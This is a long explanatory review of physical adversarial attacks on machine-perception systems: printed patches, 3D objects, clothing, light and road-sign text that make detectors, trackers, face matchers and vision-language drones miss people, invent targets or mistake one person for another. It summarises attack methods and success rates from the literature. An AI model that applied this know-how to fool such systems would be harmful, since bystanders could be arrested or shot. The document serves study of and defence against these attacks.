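# Physical adversarial attacks that make systems target the wrong people

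## What does it mean for a system to be made to target the wrong person?

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to something in the world, such as a printed pattern, an object, a light or a radio signal, that causes a machine-perception system to give a wrong output. These systems recognise people and things, then act on the result or prompt a person to act. They open doors, alert police, brake cars and direct weapons. The field grew out of work in 2013, when two research groups independently found a way to compute small changes to an input that made image-recognition networks give the wrong label. Those changes were made to the pixels of a digital file. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed some altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that a recognition model still mislabelled a large share of them (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023, *Physical Adversarial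 Attacks for Surveillance*).

Much of the research on physical adversarial attacks has aimed to hide people and objects from cameras. An attack can also make a system report a target that does not exist or mistake one person for another. An uninvolved person may then be arrested or shot.

### One image, from lens to action

Suppose a camera hangs over the entrance to a railway station, and the police have given the station's operator a watch list of wanted people. A commuter and a man on the list walk in side by side. (The scene is an invention, and so are all the scores in it.)

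The camera, which is the sensor, turns light into a grid of pixel values. A detector, a model that finds objects in an image, takes that grid and outputs a list of boxes, each with coordinates, a label and a score. Here the list has three entries: "person" at 0.91 round the commuter, "person" at 0.88 round the wanted man, and "person" at 0.34 round a life-size figure on an advertising poster. The operator has set a confidence threshold of 0.5, the score above which the software treats an output as a detection, so the poster is dropped. A threshold of 0.3 would count the poster as a person, and a threshold of 0.9 would drop the wanted man.

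*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), a paper on defending detectors, gives the usual rule for scoring such lists. A box is a true positive when its label is right and its intersection over union with the object's true box (the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together) is above a set threshold. Any other box is a false positive, and an object with no true positive is a false negative. So the poster at 0.3 is a false positive, and the wanted man at 0.9 is a false negative.

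The software then cuts out each box and passes the crop on. A classifier gives the whole crop one label, such as "carrying a weapon" or "not carrying a weapon". An identity matcher compares the face with each photograph on the watch list and returns a similarity score for each. The matcher has its own threshold, say 0.8. The wanted man scores 0.86 against his own photograph, and the commuter scores no higher than 0.41 against any photograph on the list.

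The tracker then links boxes from one frame to the next. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design. The tracker gives each object a numbered ID and predicts where its box will be in the next frame, usually with a Kalman filter, a standard estimation method that here assumes steady movement. It then compares the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes, mostly by overlap, and picks the pairing that fits best overall. If the wanted man is track 7 and the commuter is track 8, a face match in this system stays attached to track 7 even after the man turns his back to the camera.

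Last, a decision rule turns these results into action. The station's rule might be to alert a guard once a track has a face match in three frames. In a car the rule applies the brakes, and in an autonomous weapon it may open fire without human intervention. Because evidence builds up along this chain, fooling one stage for a moment may achieve nothing. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that hiding a person in one frame has limited practical effect if the system recovers the identity over time. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that an attack that hides objects from the detector must succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames, about two seconds of ordinary video, before it affects the tracker.

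In military targeting, the process that leads to the wrong person can start before there is any image. Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* divides the work into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, which roughly mean deciding who may be attacked, whether this person is one of them, and where that person is. False positives can arise at each stage, so even a perfect camera would not rule them out.

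### What the attacker knows

The best-known tool for interfering with this chain is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that an attacker has computed to change a model's output. Xiang and Mittal assume the patch is small enough that a human can still recognise the object.

How well a patch or any other trick works depends a good deal on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the station's models in full, including their internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about them, except perhaps their outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places grey-box attacks in between, where the attacker might know a model's design but not its parameters. An attacker with no access to the station's models can still compute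 an attack on a similar model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the station's models.

Wang and colleagues tested a patch-free attack on trackers, in which the attacker moves along a computed path that confuses the matching of predicted and detected boxes. In a driving simulator, it succeeded every time against SORT, a tracker whose workings the attacker knew. It succeeded up to 93% of the time against five other trackers, and up to 45% of the time in real-world tests. The real-world tests replaced the computed paths with simplified manoeuvres that a person can perform, so the last drop does not reflect transfer alone.

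### Five errors

An attacker at the station could aim for any of five results. Researchers use several names for each.

| Error | At the station | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The detector returns no box for the wanted man | Hiding, disappearance or false-negative attack |
| Invented object | The poster becomes a person | Creating, creation or appearing attack; ghost or phantom object |
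| Wrong label | The commuter's umbrella becomes a rifle | Altering attack; misclassification |
| Wrong identity | The matcher returns the wanted man's name for the commuter | Impersonation |
| Track jump | Track 7 passes from the wanted man to the commuter | ID transfer |

Papers use different names for these attacks. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) has "disappearance" and "creation" attacks. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) has "hiding" and "appearing" attacks, and shortens the latter to AA. In *TPatch* (2024), AA stands for "altering attack", which is a different error. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detector mistakes with no attacker involved, provides a neutral check on the list. Three of its six categories, as set out in *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), correspond to the miss, the invented object and the wrong label. The others cover badly placed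 boxes and duplicates. Identity and tracking errors have no counterpart in *TIDE* because they arise after the detector has finished.

The wrong label, the wrong identity and the track jump endanger bystanders most directly, because each puts a particular person in the target's place. If the system labels the commuter's umbrella a rifle, the guard goes to the commuter. Xiang and Mittal nonetheless treat the miss, where the system detects nothing, as the more fundamental danger. They argue that a self-driving car that mistakes an oncoming car for a pedestrian can still stop, while one that detects nothing may crash. This is true of a car that stops for either, but not of a sentry gun that uses the label to decide whether to fire. Xiang and Mittal themselves make an exception for tasks where the label matters a great deal, such as reading traffic signs.

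A wrong identity can hurt someone who is nowhere near the camera. If an attacker wears something that makes the matcher return a commuter's name, the commuter acquires a record of having been there. (Researchers call it dodging when the matcher only fails to recognise the attacker.) A tracker can also target the wrong person if one person's ID transfers to another. This can happen even when the detector is right in every frame. In Wang and colleagues' definition, the attacker has ID *a* and the other person has ID *b* until some moment, after which the other person has ID *a* and the attacker has a different ID. Their illustration shows a suspect's ID passing to a harmless pedestrian, with the caption "Wrong suspect tracked!" Earlier attacks on trackers mostly gave the target a new ID without necessarily keeping the old one in use, so the tracker lost the suspect but did not necessarily follow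 someone else instead.

When a system detects an object that isn't there, its detection box contains no one, so the people in danger are those nearby, such as anyone behind a car that brakes for nothing. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that many false detections can also distract the people watching the screens.

Missing the wanted man seems harmless to bystanders, but a miss can be deadly when the system was supposed to notice someone in order to spare them, such as a pedestrian in front of a car or a civilian next to a military target. Human soldiers make the same mistakes without any attacker. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) draws on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, the vast majority of which came from human error. Decision-makers either missed signs that civilians were present (a miss) or mistook civilians for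 combatants (a wrong label).

### False positive for what?

Xiang and Mittal's scoring rule counts a wrong label twice. If the detector labels a civilian "soldier", that is a false positive for "soldier" and a false negative for "civilian". Both descriptions are correct, and the term "false positive" alone is not enough to tell which error someone means.

The problem gets worse when the system applies a rule to its detections. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, imagines a weapon that holds fire if it detects too many civilians around its target. An opponent makes it detect dozens of civilians who are not there. To illustrate with invented numbers, the scene contains one tank and no civilians, but the detector reports one tank and twelve civilians. It has identified the tank correctly but made twelve false positives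 for "civilian". The weapon then calls off a strike that its rule would otherwise have allowed. Kwik classes this as a false negative, which makes sense if we are counting strikes on real targets.

It is therefore safer to define the attacks by what happens to the target. A hiding attack makes a system miss a target that is present. A false-positive attack makes a system report a target where there is none, or treat a protected person as one. The phantom civilians are slightly harder to classify because the weapon does detect the tank, but they have the effect of a hiding attack. Uniforms that cause a system to label soldiers "civilian" are also a hiding attack, even though the system falsely reports a civilian.

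The harm from a false positive depends on what the system does in response. A car that falsely detects a pedestrian stops needlessly, but a sentry gun that mistakes someone for an enemy soldier may shoot them.

Kwik also argues that the more specific the error an adversary wants, the harder it is to produce. Soldiers who want to be invisible need any output other than "soldier", while an adversary who wants a gun to fire on villagers needs one particular wrong output. This is an argument from the machine-learning literature, not a measurement, but it gives a reason to expect hiding to be easier. Kwik notes that an adversary who only wants the other side to waste ammunition needs a less specific error, because it doesn't matter to them whether the system shoots at a bus or a tree, but people on the bus would still be in danger.

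### Who carries the pattern

In much of the surveillance research, attackers alter their own appearance. Nguyen and colleagues list T-shirts, glasses, hats and certain kinds of behaviour. The wearer usually wants to escape notice or gain entry by impersonating someone else, and bears the risk if the attack fails. The walker in the experiments by Wang and colleagues is also this kind of attacker, but the other pedestrian suffers the consequences.

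An attacker can instead mark a bystander without the bystander's knowledge. Kwik describes a hypothetical adversary who hands out patterned bags at a market so that a perimeter turret fires on villagers. Kwik's shorter *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024) gives a similar hypothetical with figurines modelled on a real 3D-printed turtle that a Google classifier labelled "rifle". This arrangement differs from others because the person at risk has no reason to put down an ordinary-looking bag, and the attacker can be miles away.

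An attacker can also alter the scene or the sensor without changing anyone's appearance. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) sorts earlier attacks by whether the patch goes on the target, anywhere in the frame, on the sensor, or on an object made for the purpose. Xiang and Mittal cite work in which a patch hid objects far away from it, so searching the target for a suspicious pattern would not have found the patch. The attack in *TPatch* combines a patch with sound aimed at a vehicle's motion sensors. Kwik's battlefield example is a banner that draws fire to the building it hangs on, which might be a block of flats.

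### The word "evasion"

Security researchers call nearly everything described above an "evasion attack". In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define this as an attack that alters an input to a finished model so that the model's output changes to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice". They include printed eyeglass frames, by Sharif and colleagues, that let the wearer either avoid recognition or pass for another person, though only avoiding recognition is evasion in the everyday sense. Kwik remarks that the terminology is not fixed and that the same techniques are also called "input attacks", among other names.

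A high "evasion" rate may not show how easily an attacker can create a false target. For detectors, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists the disappearance rate, which is the share of objects the detector misses after the attack, separately from the increase in false positives. It also lists the drop in mean average precision, a single score for the quality of a detector's output. Misses and false positives can both lower that score, so a paper that reports only the drop doesn't show which of them the attack caused.

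All five errors can happen by accident, and Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental flaws out of their taxonomy. Poisoning is deliberate but happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself so that the finished system goes wrong, sometimes only when a trigger the attacker chose is present.

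## How can a printed pattern or object make a camera miss a person or see a false target?

Unlike poisoning, a printed pattern works on a finished model, and the attacker computes it with much the same mathematics that engineers use for training. In training, a program feeds the network an image, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates whether raising each internal parameter slightly would make the error larger or smaller. Engineers call this the gradient. The program shifts every parameter a little to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, calculates the gradient for the pixels instead, and shifts the pixels towards the wrong output.

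Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used this method to hide people. They started with a square of random pixels, pasted it digitally onto photographs of pedestrians, and ran the photographs through YOLOv2, a widely used detector. Their program adjusted the square to lower the scores of the people YOLOv2 still detected, then repeated this with more photographs. It also penalised colours that an ordinary printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

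All of this requires the model's parameters, so it is a white-box attack.

### Getting past the printer and the camera

In a digital attack, the model receives exactly the pixels the attacker chose. A printed pattern reaches the model with slightly wrong colours, at varying angles and distances and in varying light, and the camera adds noise and blur. Kurakin and colleagues photographed their printed images almost head-on. Other researchers then found that patterns computed in the ordinary way often stopped working after small changes of viewpoint, and some concluded that real systems might not be at risk.

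Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered this with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker lists the changes that the pattern is likely to undergo on its way to the model, and looks for a pattern that works well on average over all of them:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

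Here $x$ is the original image or surface texture and $x'$ is the altered one. Each $t$ is one possible change, such as "rotated 20 degrees and a bit darker", and $T$ is the range of changes with their probabilities. $P$ is the probability that the model gives the label the attacker wants, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over $T$. The second half measures how different the altered version looks from the original, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise that difference. Without the $t$'s, this is the ordinary attack on a single fixed image.

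The program can't average over every possible view, so at each step it averages the gradients from a small random sample of views and adjusts the pattern slightly. For a solid object, $t$ includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues also included lighting, camera noise and the colour errors of 3D printing.

The wider the range of conditions, the more visibly the attacker generally has to alter the object, and the attack isn't guaranteed to work outside that range. But because the method covers a range of conditions, the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where the camera will be. The method also defeats defences that randomly distort each image before the model receives it, because the attacker can add those distortions to $T$.

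### The turtle

The best-known result of this method is the 3D-printed turtle mentioned earlier. Athalye and colleagues altered the colours on its shell and skin, then photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The model labelled it "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16%, and recognised a turtle in 2%. It recognised an unaltered print every time. The method worked less well on a baseball meant to be labelled "espresso". The model gave it that label in 59% of photographs, another wrong label in 31%, and the correct label in 10%.

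When the model didn't label the turtle "rifle", it tended to choose a related label. The most common of these were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", so the share of photographs with some weapon-related label was probably a little above 82%.

This result shows less than it may seem to. Athalye and colleagues picked "rifle" at random from the labels of InceptionV3, a general-purpose image classifier with no connection to any weapon. The model had learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a public photograph collection. The researchers also had full access to its parameters.

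The more important limitation is that a classifier always has to give an answer. InceptionV3 chooses among 1,000 labels, and none of them means "nothing here". If the attacker pushes the score for "turtle" low enough, the classifier must pick another label. A detector can return no box, so it might identify the same turtle as a rifle, identify it correctly or miss it, and we can't tell which from the 82%. A detector also has to find the object first, at any size and anywhere in the frame, whereas a classifier usually gets a picture that the object mostly fills.

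*DPatch* (2018) tested a well-known printed patch that made classifiers label images "toaster". The patch failed against Faster R-CNN, a detector that examines roughly 20,000 regions of each image, but a pattern computed specifically for detectors worked, at least digitally. One version made the detector report the patch as an object and ignore everything else in the image, causing both a false positive and missed detections.

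### Two objectives

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt and colleagues tried to make a detector miss real objects and see false ones. The detector, YOLO v2, divides an image into a grid of 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. It gives each box a score for whether it contains an object and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. It then multiplies the box score by the highest of these probabilities and discards the box if the product is below the confidence threshold.

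To hide a stop sign, the program repeatedly lowers the highest stop-sign score of any box in the image until every box is below the threshold. To create a stop sign, it takes a box where there is no object, raises the "object here" score until it passes 0.2, and then raises the probability of "stop sign". If the threshold for the product of these two scores is 0.1, the detector keeps the box once that probability passes 50%.

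To hide an object, an attacker can lower either of the two scores but must do so for every box that covers the object. To create a false one, the attacker must raise both scores, but only for one box. Neither task is therefore simply easier. Kwik's argument that specific errors are harder to produce accounts for the number of scores the attacker must change, but not the number of boxes.

To test whether a printed pattern could hide an object from a detector, Eykholt and colleagues covered a real stop sign with an adversarial poster and filmed it while walking towards it from 30 feet away. YOLO v2 missed the sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. With two stickers on the sign instead, it missed the sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The researchers then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they treated as a black box. It missed the sign with the poster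 in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors, and the sign with the stickers in 58.9% indoors and 18.9% outdoors.

To test creation, the researchers put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers call these results preliminary and say they spent considerably less time on creation and prepared the stickers for a narrower range of conditions. The filming distances also differed, so I would not treat the gap between the two sets of figures as a measure of how much harder creation is.

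Zhao and colleagues put serious effort into both attacks a year later, in *Seeing isn't Believing*. They drove a car past either a stop sign with hiding stickers on it or a poster designed to look like a stop sign to the detector, and filmed with a phone mounted inside the car. These are the shares of frames in which each attack worked:

| Attack | Speed | Straight road | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
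| Hiding a real sign | 6 km/h | 75% | 64% |
| Creating a false sign | 6 km/h | 63% | 81% |
| Hiding a real sign | 30 km/h | 72% | 60% |
| Creating a false sign | 30 km/h | 76% | 78% |

The false sign did better in three of the four pairs. When both attacks get comparable effort, hiding no longer has an advantage. However, the test covered only one kind of object and one set of drives, and the detector ran on recorded video and didn't control the car.

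The hiding attack worked better from far away and at wide angles, averaging 89% success at 20 to 25 metres against 70% at 10 to 15 metres. The false sign worked better head-on and close up, where a car has the least time to react. On a cloudy day, it succeeded in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 metres at every angle tested.

Attacks computed on one detector sometimes work on others. Zhao and colleagues computed hiding stickers and false signs on YOLO V3, then tested them outdoors on detectors they had not attacked directly. The hiding stickers mostly worked in fewer than 20% of frames, while the false signs worked in 48.2% of frames on Faster R-CNN, 47.4% on RFCN and 56.2% on Mask R-CNN. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes a real sign hard to hide and a false one easy to create. If that's right, making a detector more sensitive so that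 it misses fewer objects also makes it easier to fool with false targets. This difference was not consistent across tests, though. Indoors, the false signs transferred much less well, and outdoors, hiding stickers computed on Faster R-CNN worked on other detectors in 58% to 78% of frames.

Laboratory tests generally overstate how well these attacks work. Zhao and colleagues found that their stickers hid a stop sign on its pole from YOLO V3 in 92.4% of frames indoors but only 53% outdoors. Detectors also learn what usually surrounds an object, and when the researchers removed the pole, the outdoor figure rose to 76.6%.

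### What a frame rate means for a decision

All these numbers are shares of frames, and Eykholt and colleagues point out that a real system would generally rely on the majority of its predictions.

Suppose a system acts when it has detected an object in at least 3 of 5 consecutive frames. (I have invented the rule, but not the success rates.) If each frame has the same chance $p$ of a detection, independently of the others, the chance of at least three is

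$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

For the false stop signs, the lowest per-frame rate in a single experiment, 25%, gives the attack about a 10% chance of success, and the highest, 79%, gives it about a 93% chance.

That is for one set of five frames. A camera running at 30 frames a second captures ten such sets in under two seconds, and a false sign only has to pass the test in one of them. At 25% per frame, the chance that it passes at least once in ten sets is about 66%. Hiding a real sign is harder because it has to stay hidden in every set. Outdoors, YOLO v2 still detected the sign behind the poster in 27.5% of frames, which gives a 13% chance of detection in each set and only a 24% chance of staying hidden through all ten. On these assumptions, even the worst result for creating a false sign succeeds far more often than a respectable result for hiding a real one.

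This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that frames are independent, which is wrong. Consecutive frames have nearly the same distance, angle and light, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, most styles of hiding sticker worked against YOLO V3 in somewhat over 50% of all frames outdoors, yet each of those styles had a run of 100 consecutive frames in which it worked more than 93% of the time. Such runs would essentially never occur if frames were independent.

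At the opposite extreme, a video either works from start to finish or doesn't work at all, so ten sets of frames are no better than one frame. The false sign then succeeds 25% of the time and the hiding poster 72.5%, which reverses their order. Real video is somewhere between these extremes, and we can't tell where from an average over frames. Hiding a stop sign also doesn't have to work for the whole approach, because a car that first detects the sign from a few metres away may be unable to stop in time.

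### Hiding people

Stop signs are easy targets for adversarial patterns because they all look alike. Thys and colleagues explain that people are harder because their clothes, builds and poses vary, they appear in many different places, they look different from behind, and they have no fixed spot for a pattern. The researchers therefore computed their patch using many photographs of different pedestrians.

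Thys and colleagues tested three versions of the patch on YOLOv2, at a threshold where it found everyone in the unaltered photographs. It found 78% of people with a patch designed to lower only the "person" probability, 26% with one designed to lower only the "object here" score, and 39% with one designed to lower the product of the two. With a patch of random noise, it found 87%. These tests used digital patches. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed version and say it worked quite well when held in the right position, but they give no figures for this.

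One of the patches aimed at the "person" label came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector reported it as one. The patch was meant to hide people but accidentally created a false object, because lowering the score for one label can raise the score for another.

Later attacks used whole garments instead of a hand-held card. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes clothes covered in a repeated pattern, so that the attack works from any side, and camouflage clothes designed to look natural. It describes an attack on a person detector as successful when the detector fails to locate people, and doesn't mention making it detect people who aren't there.

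Printed patterns can still fool the newest detectors, though older patterns work less well. *AdvReal* (2025), which computed a clothing pattern using flat photographs and 3D models of clothed people together, achieved an average success rate of 70.13% in physical tests against YOLOv12, compared with 21.65% and 19.70% for two earlier methods. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed from a moving car as it approached a person with a sheet of paper on their chest. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but didn't find them at all when the pattern was printed on it.

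Distance is still a weakness for printed patches. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report strong digital results, including a patch that cut the average precision of YOLOv9 to 6.95% of its normal level on a set of pedestrian photographs. But they tested the printed patch only at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees, with 20 trials for each combination. They call 1.5 metres "far-range", although surveillance cameras often view people from farther away.

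In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain why adversarial patterns often fail at long range. Attackers usually simulate distance by shrinking the image, but air also scatters light and shifts colours towards that of the sky, the camera's optics and sensor blur fine detail, and its software adjusts contrast and sharpness. When the researchers simulated these effects, they found that only coarse shapes survive at long range, and that the shapes that work there can differ from those that work close up. They therefore used coarse shapes for long range and fine texture for short range, and report that the resulting patterns work at varying distances against several detectors. Older patterns failed at long range partly because attackers simulated distance poorly, so deployers shouldn't rely on distance for protection.

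Thermal cameras, which form an image from heat, are vulnerable too. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021), people carried a board of small warm bulbs, and the detector's average precision fell by 34.48%. A blank board of the same size lowered it by 14.91%, so a good part of the effect came from covering some of the body.

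Five years later, a group with the same lead author put insulating material inside ordinary-looking clothing, where it shows up on a thermal camera as a pattern of dark squares. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) filmed volunteers turning on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres. YOLOv9 missed people wearing the clothing in 80.11% of images indoors and 76.85% outdoors. It missed people in ordinary clothes in 7.12% of images indoors and 8.38% outdoors, and people whose clothes had the same insulating pieces in random places in 26.53% and 23.03%. The comparison with random placement makes the result convincing because it shows that most of the effect comes from the computed arrangement. The pattern fades in hot weather, when the insulation is about as warm as the body.

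The attack worked more often at higher confidence thresholds. Lowering the threshold would help prevent it but cause more false detections.

### False vehicles, people and weapons

Researchers have done far less work on making detectors report things that aren't there. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, say that such attacks "remain poorly studied" for camera-based 3D detectors, which help self-driving cars judge where objects are. Their summary of the field lists four papers that use patches to hide objects from these detectors and one that creates a false object. They see no good reason for the imbalance, since hiding a car normally requires access to it, while anyone can lay a poster on a road.

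Their own attack uses a poster that resembles road surface. They ran 2,000 digital trials on each of six detectors, with the poster 7 to 10 metres ahead of or behind the camera car. The detectors reported a vehicle within 2 metres of the poster's centre in 37% to 63% of trials, compared with 1% to 2% without the poster. Any detection with a confidence above 0.1 counted, which is a low threshold, and the rates with the poster fell to between 8% and 29% when the false vehicle had to be within half a metre. The researchers also ran physical tests, which they say confirm the threat.

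For comparison, a flat picture of a real vehicle fooled the six detectors in 6% to 45% of trials. An attacker who only wants a false detection may therefore need only a good photograph, with no adversarial pattern. The computed poster has a higher success rate and is also disguised, since a person checking the camera image would see a patch of road.

Solid objects can also make a detector see a false target. In the physical test in *SABER* (2025), researchers placed a specially shaped and coloured object near a parked car, and the detector reported two cars. A plain grey cylinder in the same place did not have this effect. The researchers present this as an example and don't report how often it works.

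None of these false objects is a person. Zhao and colleagues list "person" among the things they made a detector report, but they published measurements only for stop signs and put the others online as video demonstrations. I found no creation attack from 2025 or 2026 that targets the "person" class, but I don't take that as a sign that it is difficult. The objective is the same with a different label, and a detector that reports a vehicle when shown a flat picture may well report a person when shown a different one.

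Researchers have studied weapons even less. *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples* (2021) tested commercial weapon-detection services by digitally adding a faint, see-through white patch to photographs of weapons, aiming to make the services miss the weapon or label it as something else. I know of no published physical test in which a detector reported that an unarmed person was carrying a weapon, and the turtle is still the closest example.

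Some drones and robots now use vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text. Because these models can read, written words can fool them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for the sign wording, colour and position that best misled such systems. One target was CloudTrack, which searches drone footage for an object described in words. It identified an ordinary car with "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" written on it as the police car the drone was looking for. The attack succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases on CloudTrack in simulation, and in at least 87% in the best tests with a real robotic vehicle.

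The attack makes the system mislabel a real car, so whoever is in it becomes the target. The researchers had to be able to query the model and know its instructions, but they didn't need its parameters. The sign's colours could change the result. When the researchers held up a sign reading "Proceed" in front of a driving system at a crossing with pedestrians, the system correctly decided to stop, but when they changed the sign's colours, it decided to go.

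## Can one person be made to pass for another?

A sign with the right words on it can make a drone mistake an ordinary car for a police car. Face recognition has to make finer distinctions, between people who look broadly alike, and it does this by measuring how similar two faces are.

### Faces as directions

A face recognition model is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, which engineers call an embedding. Training pulls together the embeddings of photographs of the same person and pushes apart those of different people. Software can treat each embedding as an arrow and compare two faces by the angle between their arrows. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) gives the usual formula:

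$$J = \cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}, \qquad \text{match if } J > \delta$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the embeddings of the two photographs, and $J$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between these two vectors. $J$ equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If $J$ exceeds the match threshold $\delta$, the software treats the two photographs as showing the same person.

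Operators choose $\delta$ according to how many false matches they will accept. Komkov and Petiushko (2019) note in *AdvHat* that on one benchmark the threshold for ArcFace, a widely used public model, rises from 0.328 to 0.823 as the false acceptance rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. A face counts as the stored person if its arrow lies within about 71 degrees of the stored one at the loose setting, or about 35 degrees at the strict one. The threshold therefore sets the width of a cone around each stored photograph's arrow.

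A phone or passport gate performs verification, comparing a face only with that of the person the user claims to be. A watch-list camera, like the one at the station, performs identification, searching the whole list for the closest match. Without a threshold, it would match every commuter with somebody. Each extra photograph on the list gives an innocent face another chance to match, which matters a lot when nearly everyone who walks past is innocent. Police also run searches after a crime to identify an unknown face, and these searches often return the closest candidates, however low their scores.

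Impersonating someone is harder than dodging recognition, because the attacker has to enter the small cone around one particular person's photograph, rather than leave the cone around their own in any direction. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in 512 dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.044, so even the loose threshold of 0.328 is more than seven standard deviations away. Real faces aren't spread evenly and some people look alike, but a random change to a face will almost never make it match a chosen stranger's.

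Attackers therefore compute the change with the same gradient method that produces a patch. The program lowers $J$ between the altered face and the attacker's own photograph to dodge recognition, or raises $J$ between the altered face and the target's photograph to impersonate the target.

### Glasses and hats

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, tested both aims with printed eyeglass frames. They trained one network to recognise 10 people and another to recognise 143, and had full access to both. Three of the researchers, whom both networks could already recognise, wore the frames in a windowless room at a fixed distance from the camera. The researchers took 30 to 50 photographs per attempt. The table's last column counts only the photographs in which the target's probability also passed a threshold.

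| Wearer | People the network knew | Dodging | Person to impersonate | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B | 10 | 97.22% | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C | 10 | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

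Dodging worked at least 80% of the time for everyone. Impersonation worked very well for some pairs and badly for others, and with a threshold it failed completely for two of the six pairs. The researchers drew the targets at random, so a real attacker who could choose among many targets would probably do better.

Wearer C had trouble even when dodging the smaller network, and needed larger frames to reach 80%. Sharif and colleagues suspect that this was because the network associated glasses with C, the only one of the three wearers who wore them in the training photographs.

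Without a threshold, these networks can't label a face as unknown, so every successful dodge in the table gave the wearer somebody else's name. Sharif and colleagues define dodging as being misidentified as any other face. On a system like this, a person who only wants privacy could put a stranger's name in the record.

The same group improved the eyeglass frames in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018). According to *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026), the system identified the person as the target in an average of 67.58% of video frames in the impersonation tests, though the test set was small.

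Komkov and Petiushko tested only dodging, using a printed sticker on a hat pulled down to the eyes. They used ArcFace's internals to compute a sticker for each of ten people aged 5 to 36, and many of the stickers came to look like raised eyebrows. They published similarity scores instead of a success rate, because success depends on where the operator sets the threshold. In most cases the sticker cut the wearer's similarity to their own photograph by more than 0.5. Nine of the ten ended up at 0.2 or below, under even the loose threshold of 0.328.

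The researchers also compared each wearer with 1,000 strangers from a public photograph collection. With the sticker on, the closest stranger almost always scored as a closer match than the wearer's own photograph, although they had not aimed for this. A strict threshold might reject that stranger, but a search that lists the closest candidates would rank the stranger above the wearer.

### Light, screens and radio

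Unlike a printed accessory, which suits one target at a time, a projector can change its pattern immediately. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) projected computed patterns onto the attacker's face, either to impersonate someone or to avoid being recognized. In preliminary experiments with 50 subjects, they fooled two open-source face recognition systems and one commercial one, in white-box and black-box settings. The attacker needs a photograph of the person to impersonate and must know the lighting at the site fairly well, because ordinary light mixes with the projected pattern. *Invisible Mask* (2018) used infrared light, which cameras pick up but people can't see. In over 70% of cases in a large dataset, the study found a pattern that infrared light could produce.

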